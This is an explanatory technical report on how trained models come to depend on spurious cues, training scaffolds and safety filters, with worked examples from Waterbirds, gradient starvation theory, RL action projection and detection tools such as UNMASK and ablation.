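# Unintended dependencies in trained models: how they form, whether they become entrenched, and how to detect and remove them

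## What it means for a model to depend on something it should not need

A trained model has an unintended dependency when its performance or safe behaviour drops after someone removes a feature or component that the task does not require. The best-known cases are image classifiers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) cite networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens instead of signs of the disease. Such a network can look accurate while the tokens correlate with the diagnosis, but there is no reason to expect it to stay accurate in a hospital that uses different tokens.

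Anything a model depends on in this way can be called an "auxiliary component", whether it is a cue in the data, a part of the network, a prompt or an outside filter. Some auxiliary components enter unnoticed with the data. Engineers add others deliberately to help training get started, intending to remove them later, and then find that the model fails without them.

### Training, fine-tuning and policies

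A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights and written together as θ. It takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes an output, such as a probability for each possible label. The earlier layers of the network turn the input into an internal description, usually called a representation, and the last layer computes the output from a weighted combination of the items in that description.

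A loss function ℓ scores each output against the correct label y, and lower is better. Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

θ̂ = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; (xᵢ, yᵢ))

Papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The search proceeds by gradient descent. At each step the training program works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss L fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

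θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and one full pass through the data is an epoch. Nothing in the rule separates a good reason for a right answer from a bad one. If the metal token lowers the average loss, the update strengthens the network's use of the token.

Fine-tuning is the same training procedure, but it starts from the weights of an already trained network instead of random values, and it usually uses a smaller and more specific dataset.

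Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of correct labels. An agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, and training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over time. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The open textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes it simply as the behaviour of an agent. When a neural network computes the policy, "training the policy" means changing that network's weights.

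### Three kinds of dependency

The auxiliary component may be a feature of the data. A core feature determines the right answer, while a spurious feature only correlates with it in the training data. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) makes these definitions exact with artificial data. One function of the input bits always gives the label, and a simpler function of other bits agrees with the label with a probability that the researchers set. Examples where the two features agree form the majority group, and examples where they disagree form the minority group. In the experiments, networks retained the spurious feature in their representations even after they had fully learned the core feature. Finding a cue inside a network is therefore not enough to establish a dependency, which also requires that the network's answers get worse when the cue is removed.

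A model can also depend on a part of the network or of the training setup. In *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on a recall task. The network reads a list of keys and values, then is given one of the keys again and has to produce the matching value. They added a learned bias to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. The bias favours positions at particular distances, and a gate between 0 and 1 controls its strength. When training could set the gate freely, the finished networks answered 77.2% of queries correctly with the bias active and 9.5% with the gate set to zero.

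Such a component is a scaffold if its makers add it to help training and intend it to be removable afterwards. Some scaffolds do less damage than others when removed. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) studies an extra computation that reconditions a network's memory each time the network reads from it. Aquino-Michaels removed this step from nine networks that had learned their task with it. Seven of them still solved the task, but mean accuracy fell from 97% to 88%, which indicates a partial dependency.

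A model can also depend on a safety scaffold, which keeps its behaviour safe while it learns or operates. Examples include a filter that overrides a robot's dangerous movements and a prompt that tells a language model to refuse certain requests. If a model depends on the scaffold, removing it makes the model's behaviour less safe but may not affect task performance, so an ordinary accuracy test can miss the dependency. *CBF-RL* (2025) trains robots with such a filter, aiming for a policy that stays safe once the filter is off.

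We distinguish these cases because removing the component involves different work in each. A developer can zero a gate with one line of code. Testing for dependence on a spurious feature, such as the background of a photograph, requires new images in which the feature is missing or misleading. Switching off the filter on a physical robot to test the policy can break the robot or hurt someone.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

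The standard example of a spurious feature is a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird (gulls, pelicans, ducks and the like) or a landbird. The scene is either water, meaning ocean or lake, or land, meaning bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. Using the group counts that *ExMap* (2024) lists, the 4,795 training images divide as follows:

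| Bird | Background | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

(Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four counts against the wrong groups. Sagawa and colleagues are explicit that the group of 56 is waterbirds on land.)

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right, but it would get every image in the two minority groups wrong. Average accuracy barely reflects this failure because those groups make up only 5% of the data. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

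Sagawa and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% in the worst group. When they stopped training after one epoch, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, which is close to what the background-only classifier would score. The fully trained model's accuracy on the training images was 100% in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the weakness appeared only on new images.

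This benchmark's test set places each type of bird on land and water equally often, so that there are enough minority images to measure. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight their average by the group shares in the training set, because a plain average would count the minority groups far more heavily. Averages from different papers are comparable only if they use the same weighting. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on this weighting, but it varies a good deal between implementations. For ordinary training, Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9% and Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, report 69.1%, against the original 60.0%. Because of this variation, a repair method that claims a ten-point gain needs a baseline from the same code.

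Worst-group accuracy also requires someone to define the groups. Waterbirds' designers did this in advance, but in medicine, as Gourabathina and colleagues point out, the patients whom a model fails are often unlabelled or not known beforehand. The metric leaves out any group that nobody has identified.

### The immediate gap and the lasting gap

A drop in accuracy when something is removed shows that the model depends on it, but not how hard that dependency is to eliminate. People often confuse the two, so this report uses a separate measure for each. The names and definitions below are working ones, not standard terms in the field.

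The immediate gap is the model's performance with the component minus its performance without it, with no training in between:

immediate gap = P(M, with) − P(M, without)

The lasting gap needs more work. The developer retrains model M without the component for a fixed budget, such as a set number of steps, and gets a new model M′. The yardstick is a comparison model R, similar in design and training, that does the task without relying on the component:

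lasting gap = P(R, without) − P(M′, without)

Suppose a network sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and in the training photographs a ruler lies beside most of the poisonous ones. The network scores 95% with the rulers in their usual places and 60% with them edited out, so the immediate gap is 35 points. The developers then train it for another 1,000 steps on photographs without rulers, and it reaches 91%. A second network of the same design, trained on ruler-free photographs from the start, scores 93%, so the lasting gap is 2 points. The original network would have been dangerous to use in a forest, where there are no rulers, but brief retraining removed nearly all of the dependency. If the retrained network had stalled at 65%, the immediate gap would still be 35 points, but the lasting gap would be 28.

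On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues took an ordinarily trained network with 98.1% mean accuracy and 74.9% accuracy in the worst group. If mean accuracy stands in for performance with the background's help, the immediate gap is about 23 points. They then retrained only the last layer, on a small set of images in which the four combinations of bird type and background were equally common, and worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%. In a separate experiment, a network they trained on balanced data throughout reached 91.9%, so there is essentially no lasting gap. Retraining the last layer also lowered mean accuracy to 94.2%, because a background that matches the bird does help and the new layer made less use of it.

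The recall networks of Yang and colleagues behaved quite differently. Their immediate gap was 67.7 points. After the researchers trained them for 2,550 more steps with the gate held at zero, their accuracy rose only to 17.8%. Networks whose gate had been lowered gradually during training, and which had spent the same number of steps at zero, scored 73.4%, so the lasting gap is 55.6 points. These networks are tiny, with about 35,000 weights each, and the task is synthetic, so the figure should not be extrapolated to large models. It does show that a dependency can survive what looks like ample retraining.

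Size aside, the type of component is a poor guide to the lasting gap. Most language models also contain positional embeddings, which mark where each word stands in the text. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with positional embeddings for 14,000 steps, deleted them and trained for 2,000 more. The model's loss matched that of one that had kept its embeddings for all 16,000 steps. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), an account of training a 120-billion-parameter model, reports that the same deletion immediately raised loss by about 0.12 nats, but that the loss recovered quickly. The initial rise is equivalent to an increase of roughly 13% in perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word.

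A model that never had the component is usually the right comparison for a spurious feature, but it can be badly misleading for a scaffold. In the recall experiments, networks trained with the gate at zero from the first step reached only 9.1%, because the task is very hard to learn without the bias. Measured against those, the retrained networks at 17.8% would show a lasting gap below zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the dependency had gone. The comparison has to be with a model that does the job well without the component, if such a model exists.

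When the component is a cue in the data, "without" also needs a definition, because removing the cue and making it misleading can give different results. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the same Waterbirds network both ways. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original test images, where half the backgrounds don't match the bird, and 93.7% with the same birds on plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds well, but a misleading background could outweigh what it had learned. Someone who tested only on grey would have reported a small immediate gap and missed the failure that matters in use.

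If the immediate gap is large, developers should retrain and test the model before switching the component off in a working system. If the lasting gap is large, the dependency is hard to remove, at least with that method and budget, and the developer may have to change the method or go back to an earlier stage of training. "Entrenchment" would mean that the lasting gap widens as a model trains for longer with the component in place, which can't be determined by measuring either gap only once.

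## How training produces the dependency

A dependency can form in several ways, and these affect what happens when a developer removes the component. The most familiar way starts with a cue that is easier to learn than the feature that determines the answer.

### Easy features come first

Gradient descent tends to find simple rules before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Early work mostly treated this as an advantage, because simple rules often work well on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) showed how extreme the bias can be. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the two classes using only that feature. A linear feature needs one piece, because a single threshold separates the classes. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands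 along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

One of their datasets gave every example one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, each of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. To find out which coordinates trained networks used, the researchers scrambled some of them by swapping in values from other examples, which broke any link with the label. Scrambling the linear coordinate reduced the networks to chance, while scrambling all the slab coordinates at once had no effect on their predictions. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one, and it also held for images. When each image was a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked on a photograph of a car or truck, four standard image networks ignored the photograph completely, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

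The networks could have learned the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate from the data and trained new networks on the same number of examples, the new networks reached 100% accuracy. This suggests that removing the dependency on the linear coordinate would produce a very large immediate gap, because the original network uses nothing else, but a small lasting gap if retraining works as well as training from scratch. The experiment doesn't test whether retraining works that well, since the networks that learned the slabs had never seen the linear coordinate.

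The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was the worse predictor. In another dataset, the linear coordinate could predict only 95% of labels, while each of the 7-slab coordinates could predict all of them. The networks scored 94% to 95% on new data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers scrambled the linear coordinate. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had presumably memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning to use the slab coordinates.

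These datasets are artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers had no general definition of a "feature", so they had to build data in which the features were obvious. The paper defines the term for networks with one hidden layer and establishes the bias in them.

Qiu and colleagues found a milder effect. When they made a cue agree with the label 99% of the time, their networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, only more slowly. Those networks received fresh examples at every step, so they could not memorise the exceptions, which may explain much of the difference.

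Qiu and colleagues also calculated how strongly early training favours the cue over the core feature. Their features were parities, which depend on whether the number of −1s among certain input bits is odd or even. If a four-bit cue correlates strongly with the label, the initial gradient towards it exceeds the one towards a ten-bit core feature by a factor of order n³, where n is the total number of input bits. But with "staircase" functions, where learning a small part of the function helps with the next part, the networks learned the cue and the core feature at the same time, so a method that assumes an early snapshot of the network contains only the cue can fail.

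### A proof for the XOR problem

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed the process mathematically from the first step of training to the last. An input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The third number equals the label except in a small fraction q of examples, called counterexamples here. The remaining numbers are noise.

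The third number is easy to learn because it is informative by itself. The first number is useless without the second, because inputs that begin with +1 are split evenly between the two labels. A network has to combine the first two numbers before either helps.

The network has one layer of p neurons between input and output:

f(x) = (1/p) Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x)

Training adjusts both the input weights wⱼ and the output weights aⱼ, using a fresh batch of examples at each step. LaBonte and Muthukumar track how much of each neuron's input weight lies on the cue and how much in the direction that computes XOR.

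In a brief opening phase, each neuron's cue weight takes on the same sign as its output weight. The cue weight then grows by a constant factor at each step. The XOR part also grows by a constant factor, but the additional push it receives is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic terms. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100. Soon the network's answer follows the third number on almost every input.

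The second phase takes up most of the training. By now the network is confident on the examples where the cue is right, and this confidence shrinks the growth of the XOR part exponentially. The main theorem covers a training run of roughly log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. That is enough for this kind of network to learn XOR when there is no cue. With the cue present, accuracy at the end of the run approaches 100% where the cue agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees, as d grows.

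The theorem applies only if q is much smaller than 1/log(d), so counterexamples must become rarer as the inputs get larger. It doesn't cover a dataset like Waterbirds, where they stay at 5%. It also assumes a two-layer network, inputs of ±1, training that never reuses data, and one cue competing with one core feature. Because it describes the network only at a particular stopping time, it doesn't establish whether the network would learn XOR with longer training.

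LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised calculation instead of a full proof for a fixed share of counterexamples. When q was large enough, several neurons learned XOR around step 500, while others kept the cue.

How easily the dependency can be removed depends heavily on q. If counterexamples are extremely rare, the network may have barely learned the core feature, and reweighting its existing features would then do little to repair it. If counterexamples are common enough, the network may already have learned the core feature. This must have been true of the Waterbirds network that Kirichenko and colleagues repaired by retraining its last layer.

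### Gradient starvation

The suppression of XOR in the second phase comes from the loss function. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the sign of the network's output f(x) be its answer. The margin m = y f(x) is then positive when the answer is right, and larger when the network is more confident. The standard loss for two classes, the logistic loss, is

ℓ = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Its derivative with respect to m is −1/(1 + eᵐ). With the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), this is −σ(−m), and the chain rule gives the gradient for the network's weights:

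∇ℓ = −σ(−m) · y ∇f(x)

The factor σ(−m) determines how strongly an example affects training. It equals the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label.

| Margin m | Probability of the right label | Example's weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.982 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.119 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |

Suppose a network has learned to use backgrounds, and the water behind a gull is enough to give the photograph a margin of 4. The photograph now has about 28 times less influence on the weights than it had at margin 0, and this reduction applies to every feature in it, including the shape of the gull. Because the network already has the right answer, it learns very little from the photograph about recognising birds.

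*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed it into a broader explanation of why networks ignore useful features. They borrowed the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every position right by following the arrows, and once it does, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. Learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, but the network can't play when they are gone.

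Counterexamples limit the starvation, and the same formula shows by how much. Suppose the background is misleading in 5 of 100 photographs. A network that relies only on the background minimises its loss by giving the right label a probability of 95% on the ordinary photographs and 5% on the misleading ones. The 95 ordinary photographs then have a weight of 0.05 each, and the 5 misleading ones have a weight of 0.95 each, so each group totals 4.75. Before the network learned the background, all 100 photographs had a weight of 0.5, for a total of 50. The signal for the core feature has therefore dropped to 9.5/50, or 19% of its original strength, and half of it now comes from the 5 misleading photographs.

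Qiu and colleagues prove that, in their networks, the remaining fraction is 4q(1 − q) for any share q of counterexamples. It is 36% when q is 10%, about 4% when q is 1%, and zero when there are no counterexamples. This helps reconcile their findings with those of Shah and colleagues, whose most extreme results came from cues with no counterexamples. The formula assumes that the rest of the network still contributes almost nothing to the output, so it describes only the start of core-feature learning.

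LaBonte and Muthukumar's idealised calculation contains the same product. For a single neuron that has already learned the cue, the XOR part grows at the rate

R = 2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q)

per unit of training time, meaning steps multiplied by the learning rate. R is about 0.40 when q is 10% and 0.09 when q is 1%. With a tenth as many counterexamples, XOR therefore needs more than four times as long to overtake the cue.

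Memorisation can also use up the remaining training signal. The Waterbirds model of Sagawa and colleagues memorised its rare photographs of waterbirds on land. When a network fits rare photographs individually in this way, their margins rise and their weights in the gradient fall, whether or not it has learned what a waterbird looks like. More training on the same photographs would then do little to teach it the core feature.

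In Pezeshki and colleagues' formal definition, feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that the same examples contain both. The proof considers only two classes and two weakly coupled features. It also treats the network as a linear function of its weights, an approximation that holds for extremely wide networks.

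Their experiments go beyond those conditions. In one, a network classifies handwritten digits, each coloured red or green, as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. Colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of training examples but in only 10% of test examples. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test. By itself this is weak evidence of starvation, because the designers had deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong. No network could score above 75% from the shapes alone, so colour was the better predictor in training.

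Changing the loss provides stronger evidence. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the margins from growing and so keeps the example weights from vanishing. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The penalised network still learned the colours, since it and the ordinary network both scored 9.4% on blank images with only a misleading colour. But it also learned the shapes and was less confident about colour, so shape usually determined its answer. The researchers acknowledge that they tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions, so the 68.4% is better evidence that the mechanism can be controlled than of what a developer would achieve in practice.

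A similar effect appeared in a model trained to distinguish blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. A variant of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.4% to 83.2%, but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

If gradient starvation is the cause, a developer should be able to get the network to resume learning the core feature by retraining it on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. The cue then stops producing large correct margins, so the examples regain their weight in the gradient. This should work even if the network can still detect the cue.

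### The other weights adapt to the component

A component can become necessary even if the rest of the network could easily have done the task alone. Training normally measures the loss with the component switched on, so the gradient doesn't reflect how the network would perform without it.

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the model computes

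f = w + 3v

where v belongs to the component and the 3 means that it has a stronger connection to the output. Both weights start at zero, and training reduces the squared error. The gradient for v is always three times the gradient for w, so v moves three times as far. Training stops at w = 0.1 and v = 0.3, where the output is exactly 1. The component now supplies 0.9 of it. If a developer deletes the component, the output drops to 0.1, although w = 1 would have solved the task without any help.

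Adaptation doesn't have to lead to entrenchment. In this model, the developer can then train w alone, and gradient descent takes it to 1, so the lasting gap is zero even though the immediate gap is large. Training longer with the component on doesn't change this, because the error is already zero and neither weight moves.

A model may come to depend on a component that contributes nothing useful. Suppose a component adds 5 to a signal and a later layer learns to subtract 5. Deleting the component lowers the signal by 5 and can ruin the output, but correcting a single constant would repair the damage. Replacing the component's output with its average value should therefore do much less harm here than replacing it with zero.

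Real networks don't always recover so easily. The language model of Gelberg and colleagues recovered fully after losing its positional embeddings, as we would expect if the remaining weights only had to readjust. The recall networks of Yang and colleagues recovered very little after losing their learned positional bias. Their remaining weights probably also had to learn to retrieve the value that the bias had been providing, on a task that is very hard to learn without it. A slow recovery is therefore a reason to suspect that the component was replacing a skill, though a poorly chosen learning rate or too little data could also cause it.

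### Protection can hide mistakes

A safety filter prevents the consequences that would have taught the model to avoid an error. Suppose a filter limits a robot's speed to 1 metre per second near a wall. Whether the policy proposes 2 or 9 metres per second, the robot moves at 1 metre per second and the policy receives the same reward. Researchers call this action aliasing.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares two ways of training with a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Developers can treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent then has to learn the filter's effect indirectly, from what happens after its proposals, and may end up with an unsafe policy that works only inside the protected environment. Alternatively, they can treat the filter as part of the policy and calculate gradients through it. For the robot,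 the effect of the proposal on the reward r is then

dr/da = (dr/du) · (du/da)

When the policy's output a exceeds the speed limit, u stays at 1, so du/da is zero and so is the whole gradient. Training therefore does nothing to reduce an output of 9.

This closely resembles starvation. The difference is that a misleading background still leaves some counterexamples, which provide a gradient for the core feature, while a filter that catches every dangerous action leaves none. Developers can restore the signal by penalising the agent whenever the filter corrects it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* describes such penalties for filters in the environment and proposes a related remedy for filters in the policy.

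Without such a signal, we can't tell from high reward during filtered training how the policy would behave without the filter. The policy may still be safe, for example if the most efficient route never goes near a wall. If it isn't, the robot will hit walls once the filter is turned off, and there is no reason to expect more training with the filter on to help. Retraining without the filter would supply the missing signal, but only by letting the robot hit some walls.

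### A comparison with evolution

Biologists use the term constructive neutral evolution for a similar process in which an optional part becomes essential. *Neutrally Evolving Interlocking Complexity in the Quandary Den* (Walsh, 2026) recounts two steps that Muller proposed in 1918: a working system gains an element it does not need, and then the rest of the system changes so that it can no longer work without that element. *Stoltzfus (1999): On the Possibility of Constructive Neutral Evolution*, Georgia Tech's summary of a later paper on the idea, gives the example of a computer plugged into an unnecessary extension cord. The owner later moves the desk to a spot with better light, where the computer can't reach the wall without the cord. Walsh simulated the process with teams of game characters whose moves mutated at random, discarding any mutation that lowered the team's score. Under some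 rules, extra characters made the game end sooner, so harmful moves later in the sequence were never played and could accumulate without affecting the score. Removing a character prolonged the game, and teammates began to hit one another, much as a policy's hidden errors appear when its filter is turned off. The analogy is limited because mutations are random and selection in this process only rejects harmful ones, whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards whatever lowers the loss. A useful component can therefore become essential without any neutral stage. Gradient descent can also reverse a dependency more easily. After a developer removes the component, the gradient points towards weights that work better without it, while Walsh's simulation discards any change that lowers the score even temporarily. Constructive neutral evolution is thus a reason to test neural networks for entrenchment,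 but it is not evidence that they have it.

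## Finding out what a model depends on

To find out what a model depends on, a developer lists the components it might be using, screens them on existing data, tests each suspicious one by changing only that component, and then works out where in the network the dependency lies. Screening takes little work because it needs only the model's predictions on existing data, so it comes before tests that require new inputs or changes to the network.

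Researchers can use the training setup to list the scaffolds a model might depend on. The list should include every gate, filter, prompt or extra computation that was active in training and might be missing when the model is used. Cues in the data are harder to list because usually nobody put them there on purpose.

### Listing and screening cues

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for unintended dependencies in text classifiers. Its main test case is MNLI, a crowdsourced dataset of sentence pairs. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Hypotheses with words such as "never" and "not" are often labeled as contradictions, although a negated sentence can just as well be true. The researchers trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on this task.

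GPT-4o first reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns. For each pattern, it writes a line of code that returns true or false for any example, for instance by checking whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrites any faulty code. On MNLI, this produced 625 candidate patterns. The program then discarded those with broken code and merged duplicates, leaving 172.

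The program next tests whether each pattern predicts a label, using the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A pattern needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and must pass a significance test that corrects for the number of patterns tried. It must then meet both requirements again on the 30% of examples that were held out. The program also drops patterns that appear in more than 90% of a label's examples, since these may be part of the label's definition, and keeps the ten remaining patterns that score best. Negation in the hypothesis was among the patterns kept, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Of the pairs with a negated hypothesis, 53% were contradictions, compared with a third of the sample overall.

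The steps so far examine only the data. To test whether the model uses a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava look at cases where the cue is present but misleading. They compare how often the model predicts the cue's label in those cases with how often it predicts that label when the cue is absent.

Suppose there are 200 pairs with a negated hypothesis that are not contradictions, and the model wrongly calls 60 of them contradictions. Among 400 pairs that have no negation and are not contradictions either, it makes the same mistake 40 times. The rates are p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.10, and the rate for both groups together is p = 100/600 = 0.167. The two-proportion test divides the difference by the amount of variation we would expect from chance:

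z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) = 0.20 / 0.0323 ≈ 6.2

UNMASK requires a p-value below 0.01 (a z above about 2.3), so this cue passes easily. The size of the difference also matters. With a hundred times as many cases, rates of 11% and 10% would give a z of about 3.8, but a developer might reasonably ignore a dependency that small.

All ten patterns passed this screen on both models. But the screen can't rule out that something else about those sentences causes the mistakes. Negated hypotheses might be longer or more ambiguous, for example.

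The results also depend on the list. UNMASK can only find patterns that can be written as a line of code, which excludes most patterns of topic and style. It still does better than counting words. In a dataset of toxic and harmless comments, the ten words that best predicted toxicity were all insults. UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight identity groups annotated in the dataset, including religious and racial groups, but missed "male" and "female".

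### Changing only the cue

To confirm a dependency, UNMASK edits the cue out of real examples. GPT-4o rewrites a sentence pair so that the pattern's code returns false but the correct label stays the same, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. The measurement is the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the cue's label:

Δp = p(cue's label | edited) − p(cue's label | original)

A pattern counts as a dependency if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and a paired test gives a p-value below 0.01. Nine of the ten patterns met this standard on BERT, and six did on RoBERTa. Word overlap had the largest effect. When the edits left the two sentences with at most two words in common, the probability of entailment fell by 15 points. Removing negation lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points. Three other contradiction patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although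 both models had learned from the same data. A developer who switches to a new model therefore has to repeat the test, even if the dataset hasn't changed.

The pattern that failed on both models had the highest odds ratio, at 10. It required "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava treat this as a correlation that neither model exploits. I think the result is inconclusive, because the average drop was 7.4 points, nearly as large as for negation, and the test had only 27 pairs. By their own calculation, it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

 

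The procedure was also tested on two sets of film reviews, where words like "excellent" and "terrible" strongly predict the label. It confirmed none of the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test. The edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so other words presumably still conveyed it. The classifier doesn't need words like "excellent", but it may well use them when they are present.

People still have to judge whether a confirmed dependency is unintended. For toxic comments, the pattern with the largest effect was the use of derogatory terms such as "idiot". Removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points, but many people would say such words are part of what makes a comment toxic.

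Edits can also change more than the cue. In a human audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. When several patterns occur in one text, UNMASK normally removes them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what each contributes. In the toxic-comment data, removing interjections along with other patterns lowered BERT's toxicity estimate by 24 points, but removing interjections alone had no statistically significant effect. A sensible control is to rewrite the same sentences to a similar extent but keep the cue.

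*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a system for testing image classifiers. Detect uses an image generator whose internal settings each control roughly one visual attribute. It changes one setting at a time and records the classifier's raw score for its answer. If the score drops by more than 40% and a vision-language model judges the change irrelevant to the task, Detect flags the attribute as spurious. The eyeglasses classifiers in the study were more than 99% accurate on test photographs, but in the paper's examples, altering the eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight could lower a classifier's confidence and sometimes reverse its answer. The generator's settings don't separate attributes perfectly, so a change to the glasses may also slightly alter the eyebrows.

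### Ablating part of the network

Ablation replaces the output of some part of the network, called its activation, with another value and leaves the input unchanged. It tests whether the rest of the network depends on that part, whereas editing the input tests whether the network's answers depend on the feature. The results can differ because a part that responds to water may also respond to blue feathers, so ablating it removes more than the background cue. If several parts of the network detect water, ablating one of them removes only some of the cue.

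The choice of replacement value matters a great deal. Suppose a component outputs 6 for photographs with water and 4 for photographs with land, and both are equally common. The next layer subtracts 5, so it normally passes on +1 or −1. For a photograph with water, the options give:

| Replacement | Value passed on | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | |
| Zero | −5 | An output of zero represents the component's absence |
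| Mean (5) | 0 | The average output is neutral |
| Resampled from a land photograph (4) | −1 | The two photographs differ only in the feature under test |

Zero ablation is the right choice if the developer intends to delete the component, because the rest of the network will then receive zero. It is a poor way to measure how much the network relies on information about water, since the next layer still subtracts 5. Mean ablation avoids this problem, but no real photograph produces the average value here. Resampling inserts a value from a real photograph, but combines it with activations from a different one. It also preserves whatever the two photographs share, so if both showed water, the replacement would change nothing and the component would look useless.

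*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which the type of ablation changed which parts of a network appeared responsible for a behaviour. Researchers should therefore state which type they used, and a result that appears with only one type needs an explanation.

### When ablation overstates a dependency

Later layers never received the −5 in the table during training. Suppose a unit in those layers activates only on values below −3 and makes the answer wrong when it does. Zero ablation would then cause a large drop in accuracy, but most of the drop would come from this unit rather than from the loss of information about water.

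*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that such shifts are common. It tested three standard ways of intervening on a network, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

They also built a small circuit to show how this can mislead. It has four inputs and assigns class A whenever the sum of three units is positive. The third unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for every natural input. The researchers added the average difference between the two classes to a class-B activation, (0, 0, 1, 0), which gave (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit's output rose to 0.5, the other two stayed at zero, and the circuit switched to class A. Someone who looked only at the circuit's answer would think the intervention had reproduced how it recognises class A, but natural class-A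 inputs never activate the third unit. When the researchers moved the altered activation back into the range of natural class-A examples, the switch disappeared.

Some effects appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, the altered activation makes the network choose a third class when a separate context signal exceeds 0.75. Without the intervention, no signal below 1 would make the network choose that class. A test that used only weak context signals would miss this effect.

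Unusual activations caused by an intervention are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to tell harmless cases from harmful ones. They recommend checking for units that the intervention has newly activated, moving altered activations closer to natural ones, and repeating the test in varied contexts.

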